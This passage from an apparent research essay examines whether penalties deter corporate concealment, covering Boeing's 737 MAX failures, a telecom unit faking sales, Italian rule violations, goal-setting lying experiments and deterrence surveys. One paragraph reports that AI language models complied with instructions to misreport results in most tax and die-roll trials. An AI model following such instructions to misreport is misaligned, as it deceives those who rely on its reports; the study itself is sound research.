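The FAA was a weak check on Boeing. According to the Senate Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation's *Aviation Safety Whistleblower Report* (2021), the FAA's Seattle office had 25 engineers and technical project managers to oversee about 1,500 Boeing engineers acting on the agency's behalf, or one for every 60. Enforcement actions by the FAA's aircraft certification staff fell by 90% between 2012 and 2019. Part of the decline reflected a policy, announced in 2015, of answering violations with counseling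 and training instead of fines, so the number of problems found did not necessarily fall as far, but Boeing managers had less reason to expect a penalty.

The FAA moved slowly when it did act on undue pressure. It opened a formal action in November 2018. Boeing asked for three extensions before responding, and the FAA rejected its response. The Senate committee reported that three years later the FAA was still investigating the problem.

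### Warnings from the Renton plant

Pressure on the factory floor grew after the FAA certified the MAX in March 2017. In 2018, Boeing was raising output at the Renton, Washington, factory where it assembled the plane from 47 aircraft a month to 52, with a goal of 57 the following year. Suppliers could not keep up, so workers had to install parts late and out of order, and unfinished planes accumulated outside.

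On June 9, 2018, Ed Pierson, a senior manager at the plant, emailed Scott Campbell, who ran the 737 program. He counted 38 unfinished planes outside the factory and wrote that exhausted employees under schedule pressure were "either deliberately or unconsciously circumventing established processes". He recommended stopping the production line. Campbell answered the next morning that quality came before schedule, but it took Pierson more than five weeks to get a meeting. By Pierson's account, he told Campbell that the military would halt operations in such conditions, and Campbell replied that the military was not a profit-making organization. Pierson retired in early August.

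Pierson's phrase covers both knowing evasion, which a penalty might deter, and normalization, which a penalty would not deter. Although he was in the building, he evidently could not tell which of the two he was watching.

Boeing kept raising output. By early September the plant was about 31,000 tasks behind schedule, and the *Seattle Times* reported that managers had refused workers' requests for a pause because it would affect suppliers, customers and the share price. After the Lion Air crash, Pierson wrote to Muilenburg, the general counsel and then every member of the board. The board did not reply, and he wrote to it again two days after the Ethiopian crash.

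The House committee acknowledged that nobody has found that assembly faults contributed to either crash. Muilenburg testified that Boeing had looked into Pierson's concerns and added quality checks, and that competitive pressure never took priority over safety. He also confirmed that the company had not slowed production in response. Pierson's warning reached the head of the program before the first crash and the board before the second, so structural secrecy does not explain why Boeing did not slow production.

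### Whom the penalties reached

In January 2021 the US Justice Department charged Boeing with conspiring to defraud the United States, and agreed to drop the charge after three years if the company met certain conditions. Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS. It agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion, most of it compensation to airlines and the victims' families. The criminal penalty was $243.6 million, or about 9 to 12 days' profit from the MAX at peak production, based on Moody's estimate. The crashes and grounding had cost Boeing more than $20 billion by the Senate committee's figure, over 80 times the criminal penalty.

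Prosecutors said that senior management had not facilitated the deception, and they put only Forkner on trial. They accused him of discovering in November 2016 that MCAS had been made more powerful and keeping this from the FAA. His lawyers said that Boeing's engineers had not told him about the redesign and that he was a scapegoat. A Texas jury acquitted him in March 2022. The verdict illustrates how hard it is to convict an individual when a company has divided the relevant knowledge among many people, though it does not establish who was to blame.

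In May 2024 the Justice Department decided that Boeing had broken the 2021 agreement by failing to run an adequate compliance program. Boeing agreed to plead guilty, but a judge rejected the terms. In May 2025 the two sides reached a deal worth about $1.1 billion that spared the company a prosecution, and the judge dismissed the charge that November. As of December 2026, neither Boeing nor any of its employees has a criminal conviction over the MAX. Shareholders have borne the criminal penalties, while the leaders who set the training goal have, at most, lost money on their own shares and damaged their careers.

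### Pressure after the 2021 agreement

On January 5, 2024, two days before the agreement's three-year term ended, a door plug (a panel filling an unused exit) blew off an Alaska Airlines MAX shortly after takeoff. The National Transportation Safety Board concluded in 2025 that four bolts had been missing. Workers at Renton had opened the panel so that others could repair some rivets, but nobody had recorded its removal as required, so nobody checked that the bolts were back in place. The board blamed Boeing for failing to give its workers adequate training, guidance and oversight, and also criticized the FAA's supervision. The board's explanation suggests confusion more than deceit, although a missing record misleads the next inspector as much as a false one.

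In February 2024, an expert panel that Congress had ordered after the MAX crashes told the FAA that there was a disconnect between Boeing's senior management and the rest of the company over safety culture. Boeing had reorganized the supervision of its authorized representatives to protect them from interference. The panel thought this helped but found that managers still had opportunities to retaliate against them through pay and layoffs.

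That May, Boeing surveyed about 2,100 workers. Fewer than half of the frontline manufacturing staff said that schedule pressure had not caused their team to lower its standards, according to a memo by Democratic staff on a Senate subcommittee, reported by Gulf News. Some of the others may have been neutral or unsure, so the result does not show that a majority said standards had fallen. It also can't be compared with the 39% from 2016 to show a trend, because the two surveys asked different groups different questions.

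The evidence counts against the hope that a criminal charge and losses of $20 billion would be enough to relieve the pressure on the factory floor within three years. A mechanic at Renton pays none of the fine and still has a plane to finish. But this doesn't show that the fine failed, because the penalty was for deceiving the FAA, and schedule pressure is not a crime. Boeing's staff might have become more candid with regulators while remaining just as rushed.

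No one knows how the factory would have fared without the agreement. Congress had passed a new aviation safety law a few days earlier, and Boeing was trying to restore production after a long grounding and a pandemic. These changes could have hidden an improvement caused by the penalty, or caused an improvement that would be wrongly credited to it. A fair test would need answers to the same questions from before 2021, and from a manufacturer under similar pressure that had paid no fine.

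Boeing says it has changed. It redesigned MCAS to compare both sensors and not activate repeatedly, and it repaired the disagreement alert. In January 2020 it recommended simulator training for all MAX pilots, after selling the plane on the promise that they would not need it. After the door-plug accident, it drew up a plan with the FAA to improve quality and reduce out-of-order work. Responding to the 2024 survey, the company told Gulf News that it had taken important steps to encourage employees to speak up. Michael Whitaker, then head of the FAA, expected the repair of Boeing's safety culture to take years. Meanwhile, the FAA had put more inspectors in the factories and limited MAX production to 38 planes a month, which, unlike a fine, directly restricted the production schedule.

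## Workplace observation and experiments on what unreachable targets do to honest reporting

*Middle Managers and Corruptive Routine Translation* (den Nieuwenboer, Cunha and Treviño, 2017) draws on 15 months inside a sales unit of a large telecommunications company, where a researcher was present while middle managers falsified their results. A member of the team shadowed salespeople for 273 days, observed middle managers for 20 days and held 104 formal interviews, according to *Study sheds light on how, why middle managers can coerce employees* (Diepenbrock, 2017). Investigators at NASA, Volkswagen and Boeing, by contrast, had to use documents and testimony to reconstruct what people had known years earlier.

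### How a sales unit faked its results

Senior managers had set sales targets that the unit could not meet. Penn State's *Middle managers may turn to unethical behavior to face unrealistic expectations* explains that the staff had too little training, time and product knowledge, and too few customers. The middle managers' bonuses depended on their staff's figures, and some feared for their jobs. The researchers never saw any middle manager tell senior management that the targets were unrealistic.

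Instead, the managers changed what counted as a sale. Customers who simply wanted to place an order would normally have gone to a separate service unit. The managers told their salespeople to act like customer service staff so that these customers would bring them their orders, then reported the orders as sales. They also arranged for the unit to do paperwork for the company's field salespeople, who were better at selling, and in return the unit claimed some of their sales. The managers made sure the figures reaching the company's computer system looked normal.

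Most of the orders seem to have been genuine, and the lie was about who had won the business. An auditor who checked only whether customers had placed the orders would therefore have found little wrong.

Many of the salespeople raised ethical concerns, but most complied anyway, some only because they did not want to lose their jobs. Treviño said that most would have preferred to give up on the targets, as goal-setting theory predicts when people think a goal is impossible. Managers rewarded those who cooperated and publicly shamed those who hesitated. They also chose which employees met senior management, and at a company function they urged staff to act drunk and wander off to avoid talking to executives.

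The company's leaders were therefore among the people deceived. They paid bonuses for sales the unit had not made and allocated resources based on its apparent success. A fine on the company would have barely affected the managers who were lying. But the leaders had also made the lying easy. Den Nieuwenboer said they focused on whether the unit met its targets and did not check how.

The managers plainly knew they had something to hide, because they would not have asked staff to pretend to be drunk over a practice that seemed normal to them. "Corruptive routine translation" means that managers turned a general demand for performance into a daily routine of faking it. They used this routine knowingly, although a routine can also be a sign that people have stopped noticing a problem.

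These managers already risked punishment by their employer, but they evidently worried more about missing the target. This fits the earlier calculation in which a manager hides a failed test to keep his job and bonus. It is not evidence about legal penalties, because the managers were hiding information from their own superiors and neither university's account suggests that they feared prosecution.

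The study also covers only one unit of one company. Azambuja and Islam (2023), in *Middle‐Managerial Deviance as a Response to Structural Strain*, offer some support from elsewhere. They found that middle managers broke rules to reconcile contradictory demands, and that these deviations became new norms and gave the managers power beyond their official role.

### When the rules conflict with the deadline

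The sales managers lied about their results. In many workplaces, employees do achieve the result but break the rules on how to achieve it, and the paperwork suggests that they followed those rules. *Inevitable violations* (Catino, 2026) examines two such cases in Italy.

Shortly before midnight on August 30, 2023, a train traveling at about 100 km/h killed five maintenance workers on the track at Brandizzo, near Turin. The railway required its on-site supervisor to get a traffic controller's permission before a crew could start. The controller refused in three phone calls that night. According to Catino, the supervisor let the crew begin anyway to save time, and may have thought the last train had already passed.

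Crews commonly started work before they had permission. In the days after the accident, prosecutors and unions received hundreds of reports from workers who said their employers had sent them onto tracks without authorization. On most of the network, permission still depended on paper forms and messages dictated over the phone, and a crew that waited for it might not finish in the time available. Work that ran late delayed trains, and the railway company had to pay penalties.

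By this account, a financial penalty on the company reached the people on the track because it gave supervisors a reason to hurry. Much of a penalty can therefore pass through to workers when their employer turns it into a deadline. But the penalty that reached these workers was for lateness, which they risked on every shift, while they were likely to be punished for starting early only after an accident.

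Catino's other case concerns promotions in the Italian judiciary. Since 2006, the law has required its governing council to choose court presidents and chief prosecutors on merit. A commission of six had to assess 1,050 applications between 2014 and 2018, with eight or nine reports on each applicant and about 30 indicators to calculate. A scandal revealed in May 2019 that factions within the magistrates' association bargained over the posts and that the council often ignored the files. The files made each appointment look like a judgment of merit, so they misled anyone who relied on them.

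Catino argues that violations become inevitable when written rules do not fit the work and workers see no point in them. Like Vaughan, he thinks punishing offenders leaves the causes in place. He would rewrite the rules to fit the work and seek the workers' agreement to them.

Some violations can fairly be called "inevitable." British railway rules once barred workers from standing between moving wagons, but many couplings were so short that workers could hardly connect them any other way. The word is too strong for Brandizzo, where the crew could have waited and finished late. Catino started from two known scandals and studied them through interviews, documents and press reports. His sources on the railway included defense lawyers, and he did not look for crews who faced the same deadlines but waited for permission. His theory also excludes planned fraud, so it would not cover the sales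 managers' scheme.

### Missing a goal by one word

Watching a workplace can't show what the same people would have reported without a target. To test the effect of a target, Schweitzer, Ordóñez and Douma (2004), in *Goal Setting as a Motivator of Unethical Behavior*, had 154 undergraduates play a word game. In each of seven rounds, the students had one minute to make words from seven letters. The researchers told one group to do its best and gave a second group the goal of nine words a round, which matched the top tenth of scores in a pilot study. A third group had the same goal and could earn $2 each time they reached it.

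The students then checked their own work against a dictionary and reported whether they had found nine valid words in each round. Those in the paid group took their earnings from an envelope of cash. The researchers left the room, and the students put their answers and reports in separate sealed boxes, so it seemed that no one could link them. But each student had played a final round with a unique set of letters, which allowed the researchers to match the answers to the reports.

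| Instructions | Students | Overstated at least once | Claimed nine words after finding eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do your best | 57 | 10.5% | 4 of 27 times |
| Reach nine words | 44 | 22.7% | 10 of 29 times |
| Reach nine words for $2 | 53 | 30.2% | 16 of 33 times |

Students with a goal were most likely to lie when they missed it by one word. Schweitzer and colleagues suggest that a small lie is easier to justify and a near miss is more painful to admit.

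The students had no reason to fear punishment, so an amoral calculator in the paid group would have claimed all seven rounds and kept the full $14. About 70% of that group never overstated a result. The others were selective, and only one student took money for a round without also claiming to have reached the goal. For most of these students, something other than the expected penalty limited dishonesty, and the goal weakened that restraint.

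The evidence is stronger for the paid goal than for the unpaid one. The researchers used one-sided tests, which look for a difference only in the predicted direction, and the effect of the unpaid goal on the share of students who lied was barely significant (p = 0.048). A two-sided test would give a p-value of about 0.10, above the usual cutoff of 0.05. The difference between the paid and unpaid groups could easily be due to chance.

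*Immoral goals* (Ordóñez and Welsh, 2015) reviews other studies in which goals increased unethical behavior, and Quartz's *Setting too many stretch goals can backfire on managers* describes research that found a similar danger in setting one high goal after another. But Ordóñez helped run the 2004 experiment, so her review does not independently confirm it. An exact replication by a different team would be more convincing.

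### Small lies and gradual change

Vaughan's account of NASA depends on the idea that people accept a large departure from the standard because they reached it in small steps. For years, *When misconduct goes unnoticed* (Gino and Bazerman, 2009) appeared to support this idea experimentally. In the first of its four studies, 76 people looked at photographs of a jar holding about $10 in pennies and decided whether to approve estimates of its contents. For half of them, the estimates rose by about 40 cents a round until they reached $14. For the rest, the estimates stayed accurate for ten rounds and then jumped to $14. Over the last six rounds, when both groups saw the same inflated estimates, the first group approved 52% of them and the second 24%.

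Each approval of a $14 estimate earned 56 cents but carried a 10% risk of a $5 penalty, so on average it roughly broke even. Because both groups faced the same reward and risk, Becker's rule could not explain the gap between them. Gino and Bazerman concluded that people partly fail to notice misconduct when it grows slowly.

That conclusion should now be disregarded. In February 2025, Bazerman wrote on Many Co-Authors' *When Misconduct Goes Unnoticed*, a page about the origins of the paper's data, that a direct replication of one of the studies, in which he took part, had not confirmed the original results. He no longer stands by the paper's claims. Francesca Gino was involved in collecting the data for all four studies, and Bazerman never had access to the raw data.

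Amabile, Kaplan and Cole (2023), in *Final Report of Investigation Committee Concerning Allegations against Professor Francesca Gino*, told the dean of Harvard Business School that Gino had committed research misconduct in other papers, which she denies. The failed replication leaves the normalization account supported by case histories such as Vaughan's, but without the laboratory result that seemed to confirm it, though it does not prove that people always notice gradual change.

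*The Slippery Slope* (Welsh, Ordóñez and colleagues, 2015), which Gino did not co-author, reports four experiments on whether people's own small lies lead them to tell larger ones. In one, 73 students solved math problems, marked their own answers and paid themselves from an envelope. One group could earn $0.25 per correct answer in the first round, $1 in the second and $2.50 in the third. Another earned nothing until the third round, when the rate rose to $2.50, and the rest earned $2.50 throughout. Those whose pay rose gradually cheated at twice the rate of the others, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *The Slippery-Slope Effect*.

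The proposed explanation is moral disengagement. UNC Kenan-Flagler's *Caution small ethical lapses lead to a slippery slope* gives "no one got hurt" and "everyone does it" as examples of how people excuse a small lie. The excuse makes a slightly larger lie feel acceptable next time. This resembles the rationalization that Ashforth and Anand described in corrupt organizations.

With only about 24 students in each group, the real effect could be much smaller than a doubling. A later paper, *How Does Less Unethical Behavior Happen* (December 2025), links the effect's disappearance to how satisfied people are with their pay. *When Dishonesty Becomes the Default* (2025) discusses a rival pattern, in which people cheat most at the end of a series of opportunities. That pattern alone cannot explain the result with the 73 students, because all the groups had the same number of rounds.

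In another experiment, Welsh and colleagues prevented cheating by having participants think about risks and bad outcomes just before they had the chance to cheat. This supports Arlen and Kornhauser's argument that a law deters people only if it is prominent in their minds when they choose. A manager who last thought about penalties at an annual training session may not have them in mind when he fills in a report months later.

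### Asking for a result without saying how

The telecommunications company's leaders asked for numbers and left the methods to others. In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) tested whether people are less honest when they can give orders this way, although their participants gave the orders to computer programs.

In two experiments with about 1,400 Americans, participants saw ten rolls of a die and earned 1 to 6 cents for each, depending on the number reported. When people reported the rolls themselves, about 95% were honest. Others had a program report for them. When they had to specify which number the program should report for each roll, about 75% asked for honest reports. When they chose example data for it to learn from, about half chose honest data. When they only set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize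 profit", which let them profit from a lie without spelling it out, about 15% chose full accuracy.

The 15% figure somewhat exaggerates how dishonest people were, because moving the dial even one notch away from accuracy counted as cheating. But the main findings held when the researchers compared the reported numbers instead. The researchers had also registered their predictions in advance, and the results were closely reproduced in the second experiment, in which people could choose whether to delegate. This makes the result more secure than the earlier findings on gradual change.

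The die-roll experiment is harder to apply to companies. Nobody can improve a die roll by working harder, so a participant who asked for more profit was asking for false reports. But an executive who sets a sales target may sincerely expect the staff to sell more. The experiment more closely matches a director who deliberately avoids asking how his managers will reach a target.

Human subordinates can partly restrain such a director. In further experiments, Köbis and colleagues gave people instructions that other participants had written in ordinary language. When the instructions called for complete dishonesty, the recipients complied only about 25% to 40% of the time, even though refusing cost them money. Four AI language models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, complied about 60% of the time in a tax-reporting task and 95% in the die-roll task. These models are several generations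 old, so their results are a poor guide to how current ones would respond. The most effective safeguard was an explicit ban on misreporting, added to the end of the user's instructions.

Unlike the human participants who refused in the experiment, most salespeople in the telecommunications unit objected and then did as they were told. The experiment's participants were strangers working online for small sums, and nobody could dismiss them or shame them in front of colleagues.

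### Whether targets are to blame

That contrast reflects the limits of each method. An observer in a workplace can see how a deception works when people's livelihoods are at stake, but cannot tell how common it is or whether a lower target would have prevented it. Experimenters can give similar people different instructions and measure the effect on their honesty, but the participants in these experiments played for small sums, had no careers to protect and faced no threat of prosecution. Neither method has shown how managers whose income is at stake would respond to a larger legal penalty.

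The workplace observations and the experiments both suggest that a target makes false reports more likely when nobody checks how people met it. They also suggest that people prefer lies that look respectable. The sales managers relabeled real orders instead of inventing customers, and the students claimed an extra word instead of just taking the cash.

The evidence is mixed on how hard a target has to be before people lie about meeting it. In the word game, students lied most when they had nearly succeeded, and those who fell far short usually admitted it. The telecommunications managers, however, lied about targets that were far out of reach. The most likely reason for the difference is that a student who admitted failure lost at most $2 a round, while a manager might have lost his job.

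These findings are not an argument for abolishing targets. Schweitzer and colleagues cite Edwin Locke and Gary Latham's 1990 review of nearly 400 studies as firm support for the claim that specific, difficult goals improve performance on tasks from solving puzzles to welding. In *Goals Gone Wild*, Ordóñez, Schweitzer and colleagues (2009) accept that goals can be powerful but argue that managers use them too often and overlook their side effects. Den Nieuwenboer also thinks goals can work, provided they are attainable, the company helps employees improve their skills, and someone monitors performance properly.

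Making a target attainable may not be enough to keep reporting honest. If people are most tempted to lie when they fall just short, lowering a target to a realistic level could tempt more of them. A lower target would still help anyone who faces dismissal for missing an impossible one, but the employer would also need to check the work. Schweitzer and colleagues expected goals to do less harm where others can see what an employee has done, whereas the students they studied believed that nobody would look. The employer would have to check more than the reported figures, because managers can make those look normal, as the telecommunications managers did.

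## Surveys and enforcement statistics on whether penalties change conduct

Researchers have studied how legal penalties affect people with careers at stake by asking managers what they would do in a given situation, and by comparing companies that faced more enforcement with companies that faced less. Neither method is ideal for studying concealment, because managers may not do what they say they would, and official records contain only detected offenses.

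### Whether managers think about penalties

Simpson's (1992) *Corporate-Crime Deterrence and Corporate-Control Policies* reports interviews with 59 top and middle managers at three large American manufacturers. The managers generally did not think about ethical choices at work in terms of deterrence. Legal penalties mattered to them when they considered embezzlement, bribery or employee theft, but not crimes committed for the company.

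A manager who steals from his employer has both the employer and the police against him, whereas one who misleads a regulator may have his employer's support. That might explain why the law seemed relevant to theft but remote from corporate crime. But punishment may still influence a manager who never thinks about it, since he may regard the offense as so far out of the question that he has no reason to consider the consequences.

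### Managers' answers to invented cases

Interviews of this kind cannot show whether a bigger threat would change a manager's mind. Vignette surveys come closer. They describe an invented situation, vary its details at random and ask respondents what they would do. For *Why Managers Fail to Do the Right Thing*, Smith, Simpson and Huang (2007) recruited 78 people from a consumer goods company and from business-school courses, most of them experienced managers. Each read three stories in which a manager fixed prices with competitors, paid a bribe or broke an emissions limit. In some versions, a supervisor had ordered the offense. Depending on the offense, between 42% and 60% of respondents said there was at least a 10% chance they would do the same.

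Respondents then rated how likely and how serious the consequences would be. Formal sanctions were legal ones, such as criminal charges, lawsuits and regulatory investigations. Informal sanctions included losing a job, future prospects or the respect of colleagues and family. For the informal sanctions, the researchers told respondents to assume that the authorities took no action but that people somehow learned what they had done.

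The threat of formal sanctions had no direct deterrent effect. Among respondents with similar ethical judgments and similar expectations of informal consequences, those who expected more legal trouble were, if anything, more willing to offend. The threat seemed to deter indirectly. Respondents who expected legal trouble also tended to think the act was wrong and to expect other people to turn against them, and both beliefs went with less willingness to offend. The threat's total effect was −0.27, so a manager whose expectation of legal trouble was one standard deviation above average would be about a quarter of a standard deviation less willing to offend. A supervisor's order directly increased respondents' willingness to offend and led them to expect milder informal consequences.

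Respondents put their own chance of facing criminal charges at about 39% on average, and rated the damage this would do to their lives at 9.5 out of 10. Longer prison terms could hardly make that prospect look worse, so Smith and colleagues suggested that governments might achieve more by making punishment more certain. But courts seldom convict managers, so 39% is probably well above the real figure, and managers who learned the true odds might become less cautious.

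Simpson and colleagues used a similar method in their 2013 survey on pollution. In one story a manager ignored an EPA order, and in the other he released toxins into a waterway at 200% above the permitted limit. The 161 respondents came from a steel company, a paper company and a commercial mailing list of people who made environmental decisions. In about 70% of their 237 responses, they ruled out any chance of acting as the manager did. The researchers counted the remaining responses as showing a willingness to offend.

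| Factor | Correlation with willingness to offend | Change in the odds of being willing, other factors held constant |
|---|---|---|
| Fear of informal sanctions | −0.39 | Down 51% for each standard deviation |
| Fear of formal sanctions | −0.28 | Down 43% for each standard deviation |
| Expected career benefit | +0.35 | Up 22% for each point on an 11-point scale |
| Supervisor asked for it | +0.14 | Up 83%, but not statistically significant |
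| Story about a middle manager | −0.03 | Down 4%, not statistically significant |

Suppose a manager has a 30% chance of being willing to offend. By these estimates, a one-standard-deviation increase in his fear of formal sanctions would lower that chance to about 20%, and the same increase in his fear of informal sanctions would lower it to about 17%. If he expected the offense to help his career by five more points on the scale, the chance would rise to about 54%. Simpson and colleagues concluded that credible legal sanctions and the prospect of discovery by people in the firm both discourage offending. They also found some evidence, just short of statistical significance, that informal sanctions matter less to people who expect a large career benefit.

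The near-zero figure for middle managers is not good evidence against the middle-manager account. It refers to the rank of the manager in the story, and describing that manager as a middle manager does not give respondents a target of their own that they might miss.

The differences between the two groups of respondents are more informative. Among those at the steel and paper companies, about three-quarters of whom were middle managers, fear of formal sanctions clearly went with less willingness to offend, and each extra point of career benefit raised the odds of being willing to offend by 48%. In the mailing-list group, mostly executives and often from small organizations, only informal sanctions had a clear effect. The pattern fits the idea that middle managers in large companies weigh their careers against their own legal risk. It could also be partly chance, since there were only 126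 responses from the steel and paper companies and 111 from the mailing list.

The survey also bears on pass-through, because Simpson and colleagues asked about legal penalties for both the company and the individual. The two sets of answers were too closely related for the researchers to separate their effects, but when they tested each set on its own, the threat to the individual had the stronger and more consistent effect.

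These results may exaggerate the effect of sanctions. The researchers varied the stories at random, but they could only ask respondents how much they feared punishment, not assign that fear. Someone who finds dumping toxins unthinkable may assume that it leads to arrest and disgrace. In that case, his disapproval produces both his fear and his refusal, and a harsher law would change neither. The same problem applies to the indirect effect that Smith and colleagues found.

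The researchers randomly varied whether the invented companies had audits, a hotline or ethics training, and whether they had fired or reprimanded an employee for an earlier violation. These details had much less influence than the other factors, and none had a significant effect once the researchers took those factors into account. However, the survey was small enough to miss a modest effect, and reading one line about a dismissal is very different from seeing a colleague fired.

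It is also uncertain how well answers to such stories predict conduct. Smith and colleagues cite a 2004 experiment by Greg Pogarsky in which people's stated willingness to offend closely matched whether they cheated when given the chance. This suggests that people answer such questions honestly, but cheating in an experiment doesn't put anyone's job at risk.

### Questions that identify the offense

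Vaughan objected that such surveys tell people the conduct is a violation. In her 1998 article, she pointed out that researchers also spell out the costs and benefits, which colleagues seldom do at work. Respondents are also free of the habits, training and financial dependence that affect employees' decisions. When surveys found little deterrence, she added, researchers blamed the survey design and kept the assumption that people calculate costs and benefits.

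She wrote before either survey was done, and the surveys address her argument only in part. Smith and colleagues did not tell respondents that the acts were illegal, and they asked about willingness to commit them before mentioning arrest. But each respondent read three stories, so by the second, respondents had already answered questions about criminal charges. In the pollution survey, the stories mentioned an agency's order and a permitted limit, which left little doubt that the manager was breaking the law. The sample stories also described the practice as common in the firm, which makes it seem more routine. But respondents were encountering the practice for the first time, whereas NASA's booster engineers had spent years getting used to damaged seals.

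Asking people to estimate their chance of arrest makes them think about an offense they might not have noticed otherwise. The surveys can therefore show how people respond to penalties for conduct they recognize as wrong, but not how often they recognize it as wrong. None of the stories in the surveys involved leaving a bad result out of a report, which is easier to overlook than a bribe.

### What the averages show

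Other researchers have looked at what companies and their employees actually did. The largest attempt to combine their findings is *Corporate Crime Deterrence* (Simpson, Rorie and colleagues, 2014), a review for the Campbell Collaboration, which publishes reviews of evidence for policymakers. The reviewers found 265 eligible studies of whether laws, punishments or regulators reduce corporate crime. Some used official records and others used surveys or experiments. Many reported too little information to calculate an effect.

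The reviewers sorted the rest by the kind of measure and by whether the study examined individuals, companies or regions. The table gives their main averages for studies that compared people or companies at a single point in time. *r* is a correlation, and *d* is the difference between two groups in standard deviations. Positive numbers mean less crime, and an asterisk marks a statistically significant result. The number of effects behind each average is in brackets.

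| Measure | What the reviewers counted | Individuals | Companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law | Statutes that prohibit or restrict corporate conduct | Too few studies | *d* = 0.02 (5) |
| Punitive sanctions | Prosecutions, guilty verdicts, fines and jail | *r* = 0.03 (11); *d* = 0.03 (6) | *r* = 0.08 (10); *d* = 0.20 (5) |
| Regulatory policy | Inspections, and agencies' staff and budgets | *r* = 0.10* (2) | *r* = −0.06 (18); *d* = 0.87* (8) |
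| Multiple treatments | Scores that combine several of these | *r* = 0.10* (5) | *r* = 0.11* (6) |

Most of the average effects suggest deterrence, but they are small. Even the correlation of 0.11 for companies under multiple treatments would account for only about 1% of the variation in offending. The effects of punishment were not statistically significant for individuals or companies, but the estimates are too imprecise to show that punishment is useless. For companies, the correlation could plausibly lie anywhere between −0.02 and 0.18.

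Company-level studies of regulatory policy seem to contradict each other. Those that compared two groups of companies found a large deterrent effect, while those that correlated the amount of regulation with the amount of crime found none. The Campbell reviewers speculated that beyond a certain point, more regulation provokes defiance. A simpler possibility is that agencies send more inspectors to companies they already suspect, which would make inspections appear to cause violations.

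The review is also inconsistent about the large effect, which is highly significant in its results section, although according to its conclusions regulatory policy had no significant effect on companies. A later analysis, *What Works?* (Schell-Busey, Simpson and colleagues, 2016), supports the results section. It used 80 effects from 58 studies and found that regulatory policy was the only single measure that significantly deterred companies, though not in every type of study. Multiple treatments had a significant effect on both individuals and companies. The paper recommended that agencies combine several measures, much as police forces had done against gang violence in an approach called "pulling levers".

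The 2014 review provides weaker evidence for combining enforcement measures than its term "multiple treatments" suggests. The term meant that a study had merged several variables into one score. For example, a researcher might add a manager's answers about the likelihood of prosecution and the likelihood of inspection. Such a score may predict behavior better simply because two questions capture a general fear of the law more reliably than one. It need not reflect an agency's use of several enforcement measures together, and it doesn't show which ones to combine. The criminologist John Braithwaite (2016), in *In Search of Donald Campbell*, found the review's conclusions credible within the limits of the data, but noted that the right mixture of punishment and persuasion was still an open question.

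Differences between study methods are another reason for caution. Where the Campbell reviewers could compare methods, less rigorous studies generally found stronger deterrence. Studies based on self-reports also tended to find more deterrence than those based on official records. One would expect both patterns if people who disapprove of an offense also overestimate its punishment.

For financial offenses, punishment appeared to deter companies but was associated with more offending among individuals. This does not fit the idea that only personal penalties matter. The reviewers took it only as a hint that punishing the company works better for such crimes. The finding rests on few studies, but it is compatible with the Chicago School's argument that a fined company will control its own staff.

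Averaging these studies at all is questionable. The same research team warned in *Using meta-analysis under conditions of definitional ambiguity* (Rorie, Alper and colleagues, 2018) that combining results makes sense only if the studies measure the same thing. "Corporate crime" covers a late report to a regulator, an oil spill and an international price-fixing cartel, and there is no reason to expect one penalty to affect them all equally. In *Protocol for corporate crime deterrence*, Schell-Busey, Rorie and Simpson (2020) nevertheless announced an updated review, which a catalogue of rule-of-law research lists as ongoing.

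### Inspections and pollution

Studies of a single kind of offense avoid much of this confusion, and the evidence on pollution is more encouraging. Simpson and colleagues summarize a 2011 review by the economists Wayne Gray and Jay Shimshack, who found that environmental monitoring and enforcement deter in two ways. Facilities that faced inspections or penalties improved afterward (specific deterrence), and others improved because they saw what could happen to them (general deterrence).

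Earlier studies had found similar results. Inspections, and even the threat of them, reduced emissions from pulp and paper plants in Quebec. EPA enforcement shortened the time that American plants spent in violation. Mark Cohen, an economist who also worked on the 2013 survey, concluded that Coast Guard inspections and monitoring reduced oil spills, and that the frequency of inspection mattered more than the severity of the penalty. Becker had expected this pattern among offenders who enjoy risk, but a manager who discounts a distant penalty might respond the same way.

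Besides threatening penalties, inspectors may point out a leaking valve that the plant's staff had not noticed, or explain a rule that a manager had misunderstood. Schell-Busey and colleagues thought that consistent inspections with a cooperative or educational element could have a substantial effect. Such inspections might also change a familiar practice that nobody had seen as an offense.

Findings vary, even for pollution. An earlier study by Simpson and two colleagues found little evidence that sanctions under the Clean Water Act, the main American law on water pollution, stopped companies from offending again. Studies of individual plants produced more consistent results than studies of whole companies. One reason may be that an inspection directly affects the people who run a plant, whereas a penalty on the parent company affects them only if headquarters passes it on.

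Pollution is easier to detect than most forms of concealment. An inspector can sample a river but has no similar way to find a test result that an engineer left out of a report. Even pollution figures may depend partly on honesty, because American plants generally measure their own discharges into water and report them to regulators. If the reported figures improve after a fine, the plant may be polluting less or reporting less truthfully.

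### Concealment that nobody records

Official statistics can mislead even about the direction of a change. Suppose companies hide 100 failures in a year and regulators find 20. After the legislature raises the fine, companies hide only 50, but the regulators have also hired more inspectors and now find 40% of them. Recorded cases stay at 20, so the fine appears to have had no effect, although concealment has fallen by half. If companies instead respond to the fine by hiding failures more carefully, they might still hide 100 while regulators find only 10. Recorded cases would then fall by half although companies were concealing as many failures as before.

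Any study based on certification results would have counted Volkswagen's diesels as clean for years. A study of price-fixing among American bakers avoided this problem by using prices. As Smith and colleagues describe it, Michael Block and two colleagues compared bread prices before and after civil and criminal penalties, and reported in 1981 that tougher enforcement had deterred both the companies it targeted and others. Prices can reveal collusion that no court has proved, so this is better evidence than a count of convictions. But a 1992 study of companies in basic manufacturing found that earlier penalties for anticompetitive conduct generally did not stop them from offending again, although it could count only the repeat offenses that authorities caught.

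Statistics on companies also do not show why a penalty worked. Violations might fall after a fine because plant managers were afraid, because the company had hired auditors, or because it had relaxed a target. Arlen and Kraakman distinguish preventing misconduct from policing it, but a count of violations does not separate the two. To separate them, researchers would have to ask the same staff before and after a penalty about their targets, their fears and the checks on their work. Boeing's surveys of its employees did not do this.

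According to Simpson and colleagues, Jonathan Karpoff and two co-authors tracked the consequences for individuals at 788 American companies that had faced federal enforcement for financial misrepresentation between 1978 and 2006. Of the people identified as legally responsible, 93% of the executives and 96% of the other employees lost their jobs because of it. Misrepresenting a company's finances is a form of concealment, so this is unusually direct evidence that the consequences of concealment reach the individuals responsible, once the authorities identify them.

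The study cannot include people who were never identified or companies whose false accounts were never discovered. The manager in the earlier example had only a 10% chance of being identified, so even if identification meant certain dismissal, the threat would be remote.

### How much of deterrence survives

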